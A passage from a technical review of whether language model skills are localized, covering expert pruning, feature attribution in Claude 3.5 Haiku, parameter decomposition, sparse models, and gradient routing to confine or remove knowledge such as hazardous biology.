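Lasby and colleagues ran one of the few removal experiments near the scale of the strongest models. Besides Qwen3-Coder-480B, they pruned Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Their method, REAP, scores an expert by

S = average of g(x) ‖E(x)‖ over the tokens x on which it runs,

where g(x) is the routing weight and E(x) is the expert's output. Using the average instead of the total protects experts that seldom run but contribute a lot when they do. An expert that adds 0.1 on each of 1,000 tokens has a total of 100, and one that adds 2 on each of 10 tokens has a total of only 20. REAP gives them scores of 0.1 and 2, so it deletes the first one.

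With half the experts gone and no retraining, the two models scored as follows:

| Test | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6 → 61.9 | 63.1 → 62.4 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0 → 52.2 | 55.4 → 57.6 |
| Tool use over several turns | 38.0 → 37.1 | 35.5 → 16.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.0 → 69.6 | 87.2 → 63.6 |

Coding ability survived almost intact while general knowledge fell sharply, so the deleted experts mattered far more for knowledge than for code. But both models still answered most of the knowledge questions correctly, so the remaining half was far from a pure coding model. Kimi-K2 also lost much of its ability to use tools, even though the sample text included examples of tool use, so including a skill in the sample text may not be enough to preserve it.

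### Which experts coding needs

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, tested several rules for choosing which experts to keep in two smaller models from different developers. Each rule used the same sample, which was 70 percent code and tool use and 30 percent general text. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, with half the experts removed. The results for random selection are averages over three draws.

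| Experts kept | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| Highest REAP score | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| Highest total routing weight | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Highest ratio of contribution on the coding sample to contribution on general text | 20.1 | 64.0 |
| Random half | 26.8 | 14.2 |

With the best selection rule for each model, the difference from the intact model was within the margin of error. But the best rule for Qwen lowered Gemma's score by 16.5 points. When Jha removed three quarters of the experts, Qwen's performance collapsed under selection by routing weight, the rule that had worked best for Gemma with half removed. Qwen with half its experts removed also scored significantly lower, by 4.5 points, on a second coding test, MBPP+, so the claim of no loss depends on the benchmark.

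The ratio rule, which resembles the selective pruning of dense models, keeps the experts most specific to coding and discards those that contribute heavily to every kind of text. If coding had its own self-contained set of experts, this rule should have been the best way to find it, but it failed. Jha attributes the failure to the loss of experts that handle syntax, formatting and other work common to all inputs.

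Deeper pruning also failed to reveal a small group of coding experts. With a quarter of its experts left, Qwen solved 78.7 percent of the HumanEval+ problems. If the failures came from missing specialists, the intact model should have relied more on the deleted experts for the problems the pruned model failed than for those it solved. The difference was only 1.0 percentage point, and chance could explain it. Jha also switched off random halves of the experts in 2,000 pairs of runs to measure each expert's importance directly. When the 64 most important experts in a layer were identified separately from two halves of the data, the lists overlapped about as much as chance would predict. This could mean that many experts each contribute a little to coding, or that the experiment was too small.

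Most of the damage fell outside coding. In the best pruned Qwen model, perplexity rose by 2 percent on code and 131 percent on general chat. In Gemma, it rose by about 50 percent on code and about 250 percent on general text. However, perplexity was a poor guide to ability in this study. One version of Qwen with a random half of its experts predicted code better than the intact model but solved only 31 percent of the HumanEval+ problems. Jha did not test other skills, so the knowledge scores from Lasby and colleagues are better evidence of what such pruning removes.

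Training also restored some of the lost general ability without bringing back the deleted experts. Jha took the Qwen model with only a quarter of its experts left and trained it on 1,863 answers from the intact model. This adjusted the routers and other shared parts but left the remaining experts unchanged. Perplexity on general chat fell from 30.9 to 9.4, compared with 5.2 in the intact model, and the HumanEval+ score rose from 78.7 to 84.1. The remaining experts evidently supported better performance than the pruned model had shown with its old routing.

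### How the sample text decides what survives

The choice of text for scoring the experts can reverse which skill is lost. Lasby and colleagues removed the quarter of experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used least, once on ordinary web text and once on code:

| Experts removed | Coding | Multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Least used on web text | 0.0 | 70.9 |
| Least used on code | 55.3 | 60.0 |

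This looks like an even cleaner double dissociation than the one in DeepSeek-R1, but it may not separate coding from knowledge. The code samples, unlike the web text, were formatted as chats, and only the coding tests require a written answer. Several models pruned on web text could no longer produce coherent output, so the first removal may have destroyed the ability to write any answer in a chat, including code.

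Comparisons between removing experts and removing neurons also depend on the text used to choose what to remove. Zhou and colleagues pruned half the neurons in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those with the highest scores summed over eleven domains, and compared the result with a version that REAP had cut to half its experts. The neuron-pruned model scored 73.3 percent on MMLU and 0.6 percent on HumanEval, while the REAP model scored 50.2 percent on MMLU and 87.8 percent on HumanEval. When they chose the neurons using only the five free-form groups of text, the HumanEval score rose to 63.4 percent, and the model kept 80 percent of its original multiple-choice performance instead of 91 percent. The first comparison is therefore not enough to conclude that removing neurons preserves knowledge better and removing experts preserves code better.

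With lighter pruning, removing neurons instead of whole experts did seem to do less damage. In GLM-4.7-Flash, removing a quarter of the experts with REAP lowered the score on a Chinese knowledge test from 72.2 to 55.4 percent, while removing a quarter of the neurons lowered it only to 68.1. HumanEval stayed above 90 percent in both cases. These results would fit with experts mixing neurons for several domains, since deleting a whole expert for the sake of coding would also delete its Chinese neurons. The comparison is inconclusive because the neuron method had Chinese text in its sample, while REAP's usual samples are general text and code. A stronger test would repeat the DeepSeek-R1 experiment with neurons, removing only those that a single domain relies on and then testing the model on all the other domains.

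## Learned features and weight components as units

Heads, neurons and experts are divisions that a model's designers chose, and nothing in training requires each of them to do only one job. A skill may therefore look distributed because these divisions cut across its real parts. Researchers have tried to find better pieces by learning features from a model's activations, by splitting its weights into learned components, and by training models with so few connections that people can follow them. All three methods have produced small parts with recognizable jobs. But a part that adds two digits is much smaller than the skill of arithmetic. Even if a model split cleanly into thousands of such parts, each skill could still depend on many of them and share those parts with other skills.

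### Tracing features in a commercial model

Most studies of localization use open models, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A companion paper (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on an 18-layer model.

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to imitate the MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to several later layers, and only a few features are active at a time. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

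For a given prompt, the researchers build a replacement model in which these features take the place of the MLP neurons. The replacement model copies Haiku's attention patterns and holds them fixed. Error terms, which nobody can interpret, make up any difference between the features' output and Haiku's activations. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, which they prune to the most important features and simplify by grouping related features by hand.

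The graph describes the replacement model, so any mechanism it shows needs testing in Haiku itself. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

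Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 59 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles the last digits, where a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95. This resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in the neurons of open models.

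The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps the model predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because adding the volume number to 1959 gives the right year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

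This mechanism is precisely located, but it is only a small part of addition. There are 55 pairs of last digits if the order doesn't matter, and a model that learned one feature for each pair could lose the feature for 6 and 9 and still do most sums. Removing all such features would damage addition more, but it would probably also damage the model's ability to read tables and date citations, because the features are specific to an operation that many skills use.

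### Features that languages share

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were similar. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

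The researchers could change each part of the computation separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. This replacement required about four times the features' normal activation. Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

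To see how general this is, they compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Translations shared many features in the middle layers and few in the first and last. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. A comparison of two models is only weak evidence that sharing increases with size. If it does, larger models will be harder to divide by language, because more of the features they use for Chinese will also be used for English.

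The multilingual features fit the evidence from neurons that the parts of a model tied to one language mainly select that language. However, Haiku's shared features for largeness often promote the English word more directly than its equivalents in other languages, which makes English something like a default.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose successful examples, which show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

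The graph can't show why an attention head attends where it does, because the replacement model copies Haiku's attention patterns. In the French example, the features for opposites seem to influence the answer mainly by changing where heads attend, so the graph omits a crucial link. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two heads that fetch the numbers for a sum matter because of where they attend, which this kind of graph wouldn't explain either.

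The study also doesn't measure what else Haiku loses when a whole group of features is removed. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B and found that circuits of features were about as specific to a task as circuits of neurons.

Another problem is that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, the set of features the transcoder can learn. With a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, as also happens with sparse autoencoders.

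### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by dividing up the model's own weights instead of training a substitute for its MLP blocks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the components:

- They must add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible should matter on any given input.
- Removing any combination of the components that don't matter, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged.
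- Each component should be as simple as possible.

They write every weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent, which reads one direction (V_c) and writes one direction (U_c). Suppose V is (1, 0) and U is (0, 2). On the input (3, 5), the subcomponent reads 3 and writes (0, 6). On the input (0, 5), it reads 0 and writes nothing, so removing it would make no difference. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

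A small network learns to estimate the importance of each subcomponent at each token position as a number g_c from 0 to 1. Training penalizes high values so that few subcomponents count as important. It also tests the estimates by multiplying each subcomponent by a number m_c between g_c and 1, which should leave the model's predictions nearly the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1.

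The third requirement is stricter than a simple test that removes subcomponents together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score of a wrong answer and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unimportant in that test. But removing only the second raises the wrong answer's score by 3. Under the third requirement, both are important because the model's output depends on their balance.

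Testing every combination of strengths is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample some strengths at random and choose others adversarially, using an optimizer to search for the permitted strengths that damage the model's predictions most. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce this damage.

### From toy models to a small language model

The first version of this approach stored each component as a full set of weights, so each one took as much memory as the entire model. The next version, stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced the smaller subcomponents but tested them only with random removals. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied that version to GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one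 or two of these in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to predict the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other. But after the link from Woods to golf was suppressed, the model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf.

Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversarial test and a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. Without this penalty, one subcomponent sometimes did two unrelated jobs. For a subcomponent that is fully important at n positions, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 9,970 for one subcomponent important at 1,000 positions, but totals about 8,970 for two that divide those positions equally, so training favours separating the jobs.

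The researchers applied the new method to a whole language model, though a very small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205, or 2.1 percent, were important at each token position. The number in use barely changed when the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, whereas with transcoders it grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This suggests that the subcomponents depend more on the model than on the researcher's settings.

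The pieces don't reproduce the model perfectly. The last column of the table gives the fraction of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text as well as the pieces do.

| What remains switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 percent |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82 percent |
| Important subcomponents and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27 percent |
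| Only subcomponents with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12 percent |

The decomposition also meets the third requirement only in part. It withstood about 20 steps of adversarial search fairly well, but its predictions broke down completely after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, which leaves open how much robustness is enough.

### One mechanism across several heads

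Some of the results support the idea that heads are the wrong units, because one function that looks spread over several heads is compact when described in terms of subcomponents. Like many language models, this one has a head that attends mostly to the preceding token, and other heads in the same layer do so to a lesser degree. The decomposition attributes much of this behaviour to one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights, which are the weights that together determine where heads attend. Both subcomponents extend across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had little effect.

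Identifying this pair of subcomponents made the mechanism look localized. However, the pair isn't specific to any one skill. The two are important at 97 and nearly 100 percent of token positions, so almost everything the model does may depend on them.

### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce this answer with everything else switched off, and found six. These form two paths, one that carries the information that the princess is female to the next word and one that uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. The six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model, and they also worked for "The lady lost her crown".

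The six subcomponents failed the adversarial test. When an optimizer adjusted how strongly the supposedly unimportant subcomponents were switched on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search for a set that was robust to such attacks kept 150 subcomponents. With these fully on, the same kind of attack lowered the probability only to 0.443. The six can produce the answer, but others are needed to suppress competing answers.

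The same analysis of "The prince lost his crown" gave 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence, so the model uses mostly the same subcomponents for both pronouns. The shared ones include the path from the verb, but the path for femaleness is missing from the second sentence. Removing one subcomponent on the femaleness path from the full model changes its first choice from "her" to "his", so the part that distinguishes the two sentences is small.

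Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers found them by switching off everything else at once. How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. The ordinary model never runs with its subcomponents at the strengths an adversary would choose. A small set of subcomponents that gives the right answer may be enough for someone who only wants to keep one behaviour, but it isn't enough to explain what the full model does.

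The case studies follow single words, so they do not show whether the subcomponents for a whole skill form a separate group. A group that served only arithmetic, for instance, would be evidence that the skill is localized. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for combining subcomponents that the model uses together into larger components, but they seldom used it because most subcomponents were interpretable alone.

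It is also uncertain whether the method works in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model four texts on which one component was active and a fifth from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20 percent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 62 percent for components from their own method. Their method ties each component to an activation feature and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final predictions. It works on single matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it omits the requirement that components withstand removal in any combination. That requirement was part of what made the original decomposition a strong test, though it had mixed or negative effects in their experiments.

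### Training models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a model to be easier to read instead of taking apart a finished one. Gao and colleagues did this in 2025 with a transformer for Python code, forcing about 99 percent of its weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the remaining weights form compact, readable circuits for specific behaviours. In 2026 Drori trained a model with about 98 percent of its weights at zero on simple stories, along with an ordinary dense model of the same design. The sparse model has a dense output stage, which recovers some of the performance lost to sparsity.

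A readable circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore studied single weights over the whole range of training text. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short computer programs to describe those places, such as "after a verb of speech". To test a description f, they kept the weight only where f applies and measured

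recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀),

where L₀ is the intact model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss when the weight works only in the described places. They also calculated the recovery when the weight works everywhere except in those places. A good description has a high value for the first and a low value for the second.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the loss rises by only 0.0002 when the weight is active only at the positions its description covers, the recovery is 0.8. If it rises by 0.0009 when the weight is active only at the other positions, the recovery is 0.1. A description passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and it applies to no more than half of all positions. This one meets the two recovery thresholds. The limit on positions excludes descriptions that are true almost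 everywhere.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 percent | 15.0 percent |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 percent | 0.4 percent |

The comparison between the two Drori models is the fairest because they share a design and training text. Sparsity clearly helped, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models had a reliable description, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in each sparse model did not. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

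Sparse circuits may also be readable but unfaithful to the model. A sparse model's weights are its actual parts, so there is no learned substitute that might work differently. But if researchers find a circuit by keeping a few weights and switching off the rest, it can leave out parts that the intact model needs, like the six subcomponents that predicted "her". Removing one weight at a time avoids choosing a circuit but can miss weights that back each other up. Even a fully faithful account would describe only the sparse model. A dense model trained on the same text might do the task differently.

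Sparsity alone does not separate skills either. The sparse models have tens of thousands of nonzero weights, and a weight with a clear role after verbs of speech may contribute to dialogue, grammar and plot.

### Whether neurons were the wrong pieces

Some researchers now doubt that neurons need replacing as units of analysis. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network made sense, but nearly all did after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It conflicts with the reasoning behind parameter decomposition, although both come from the company Goodfire.

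Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. They also describe facts as both distributed and interpretable. If they are right, interpretable neurons don't imply localized capabilities, since a model may spread a fact over many neurons that are each interpretable.

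Two leading teams now put less effort into assembling such pieces into a full explanation of a model. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year toward work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for problems that don't show up in their written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

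This change of priorities is not evidence that skills are distributed. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate recent cases of unwanted behaviour and the worry that written reasoning will reveal less about what models are doing. A developer may also be able to disable a skill without fully explaining the model, much as Bair and colleagues found the mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B from test scores alone.

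## Confining an ability to chosen parameters during training

Researchers studying a finished model have to search for the parts that a skill depends on, but developers can try to choose those parts before training. With ordinary fine-tuning, they can at least see where an improvement ended up by comparing the model with its earlier version. Since 2024, several teams have gone further and confined much of what a model learns about one subject to a small reserved set of weights.

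### Where ordinary fine-tuning puts an improvement

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers, left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread almost evenly over nearly all layers and matrices, so they were not localized. They can also be numerous, since 5 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a less even pattern, with most changes in the intermediate layers.

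Rounding explains much of the sparsity of weight updates in reinforcement learning. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, so a weight of 0.5 stays the same unless an update changes it by at least about 0.002. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), most updates in reinforcement learning are smaller than that, and the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only amplifies reinforcement learning's tendency to avoid changing certain influential weights.

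An earlier method, grafting, tests which of the changes matter. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model of about 100 million parameters, on tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. They then copied a few of the tuned weights into the original model:

θ_graft = γ θ_tuned + (1 − γ) θ_original,

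where γ is 1 for each copied weight and 0 for all others. Their search started from the weights that had changed most and adjusted the selection to reduce errors. Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 percent of the model, were enough to keep about 95 percent or more of the tuned model's accuracy. In a model tuned on eight tasks at once, the sets for different tasks hardly overlapped, and grafting one set helped mainly its own task and similar ones.

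When the model was tuned on a single task with AdamW, a very common training algorithm, no small set of parameters worked well unless the researchers also penalized the total movement of the weights. Tuning on several tasks at once produced small sets that worked even without the penalty.

A graft also depends on the weights outside the selected region. When Panigrahi and colleagues set those weights to zero instead of their original values, the model failed at the task, even if the region covered 90 percent of the weights. For example, the original model might already compute a number f that is +3 for favourable reviews and −3 for unfavourable ones, but the weight connecting f to the score of the answer "great" is 0. Fine-tuning raises this weight to 0.5, which adds 1.5 to the score for a favourable review and subtracts 1.5 for an unfavourable one. Copying this one weight into the original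 model transfers the whole improvement, but f still depends on every weight involved in reading the review.

In a more extreme case, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, which control a small addition to the weights of a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The model then solved 91 percent of GSM8K problems. These numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to store a method for solving word problems, so the training must mainly have changed how the model used skills it already had.

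Nguyen and colleagues improved SmolLM3's arithmetic without any training, by zeroing at most three attention heads. They tested three models of 3 billion parameters on four tasks each. They zeroed each head separately on practice questions, kept the ten most promising, tried every combination of up to three, and measured the best combination on new questions. Accuracy rose in all 12 cases, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points, with a median gain of 2.1.

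Nguyen and colleagues show in theory how training could produce a head that hurts performance on one task. Their toy model has three heads and should ignore a certain input on task A but multiply it by a on task B. Training on both tasks makes the model multiply the input by a/2, which gives a squared error of a²/4 on each task. If one head carries this input and nothing else that matters, which has probability 4/9, removing that head lowers the error on A to zero and raises the error on B to a². They offer this as one possible explanation for the gains in real models.

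### Reserving weights for one subject

Ordinary training updates each weight using a gradient, which shows how changing that weight would affect the model's loss on a text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these gradients depending on the text's subject. Text on a chosen subject then mainly updates a reserved part of the network, which the developer can delete after training.

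Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently. If the reserved subject is biology, the rules are:

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
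| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

Suppose an ordinary weight and a reserved weight both equal 1.00, their gradients on an article about cells are 0.4 and 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the article is labelled as biology, the program sets the ordinary weight's gradient to zero, so that weight stays at 1.00 while the reserved one moves to 0.98. If the article has no label, the ordinary weight moves to 0.96 and the reserved one to 0.98. Text with any other label trains the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets all reserved weights to zero.

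### Why unlabelled text also updates the reserved part

Unlabelled biology articles could still teach biology to the ordinary weights, which the method is meant to prevent. Cloud and colleagues propose that the reserved weights absorb most of this learning. Training on labelled articles builds biology features in the reserved weights. These features then also help predict unlabelled biology articles, so the ordinary weights have fewer errors to learn from.

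Reserved features that help predict a word weaken the training signal to the ordinary weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct word's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If p is 0.1 without the reserved features, the gradient is −0.9. If the features raise p to 0.8, the gradient shrinks to −0.2, so the ordinary weights receive less than a quarter of the original signal.

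Shilov and colleagues checked this in a model with weights reserved for Spanish. When they treated test texts as unlabelled, Spanish text produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved weights than in the ordinary ones. The evidence is weaker for the ordinary weights, whose gradients were about equally large for Spanish and English. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

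Absorption seems to require the reserved part to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues did not find absorption in DEMix, an older design in which each text passes through only one expert per layer. Unlabelled text on the reserved subject went to the general expert, which learned it.

### Removing virology, Spanish and biology

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the damage. Even after further training on two of the biology texts, the loss on such texts remained 0.18 above its original value (about 20 percent higher perplexity),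 compared with 0.03 (about 3 percent) on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation barely changed the result, so the neurons had learned more than how to predict those tokens.

Selective gradient masking gave cleaner results, though in smaller models. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. In one test they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the equivalent of 0.7 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage decreased as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

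A more realistic test used a model of 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia with some weights reserved for biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. An automatic classifier labeled the articles, which left some biology in many of those labeled as other subjects. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training with about 5 percent less compute.

### Comparison with leaving the text out

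A simpler way to keep a model from learning biology is to filter biology articles out of the training text. Shilov and colleagues compared their masking method with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also retained more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. The filtered models were better at general subjects, since they spent all their training on other text.

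The researchers then retrained every model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 350 steps for the masked model, 350 for the strictly filtered one and 325 for the weakly filtered one. It took 50 steps for a model that had learned biology normally and then undergone RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal states on one subject. The filtered models share the masked model's design but had little chance to learn biology, so they provide much of the comparison missing from the pruning experiments. The masked model recovered about as slowly as they did, so it seems to have retained little hidden knowledge of the subject. Part of its slow recovery may come from its weaker general performance. Once the researchers allowed for this, the later stages of its recovery looked much like those of the weakly filtered model.

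Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more effectively by removing individual medical tokens instead of whole documents from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match their largest token-filtered model on medical text with 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Shilov and colleagues filtered whole articles, so their results don't show whether masking would also beat token filtering. But masking has the practical benefit of producing two models from one training run, one with the reserved knowledge and one without it.

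### Separate modules for several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects by adding a small module for each one to every MLP block. General text always updates the shared weights. Text on a reserved subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The developer can then switch any combination of modules on or off.

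Performance here is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. In a story model of 26 million parameters, the ratio was 0.95 for topics whose module was on, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered text. For stories about deadlines, it was 0.61 with the module off and 0.65 when those stories were filtered out of the training text. Even a model that has never seen such stories can predict them fairly well, because they consist mostly of ordinary English. The module holds only what is specific to the topic, and the shared weights hold the rest of the skill.

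An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp programming. With complete labels, it performed about as well as five filtered models while using a fifth of their total training compute. Small adapters trained afterwards on a general model also did about as well, but they interfered with one another when several were active. When only half the text was labeled, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters.

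The modules also worked about as well as filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

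### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods have to start before the model learns the subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to relocate knowledge in three already trained mixture-of-experts models of roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters. They added eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that were much more active on hazardous text than on general text. In further training, hazardous text updated only the new experts, and general text updated only the old ones. Extra penalties trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.

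They then deleted the new experts and used RMU to remove what remained of the ability. The table shows scores for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on MMLU and on the hazardous-biology questions of WMDP, where guessing scores 25 percent. The further training was ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens without life-science material.

| Version | Hazardous biology | After further training | MMLU before further training |
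|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | – | 78.6 |
| Cleanup only | 41.6 | 78.8 | 81.8 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 63.0 | 77.2 |
| Same, but with the new experts put back for further training and deleted again | 32.4 | 42.8 | 77.2 |

Restoring the new experts after the cleanup raised the biology score from 32.4 to 80.8, so they contain much of what the test requires. In another of the three models, deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts left it at 78.9. Ten biology and health subjects close to the target make up 15 percent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the decline in MMLU score across the three models.

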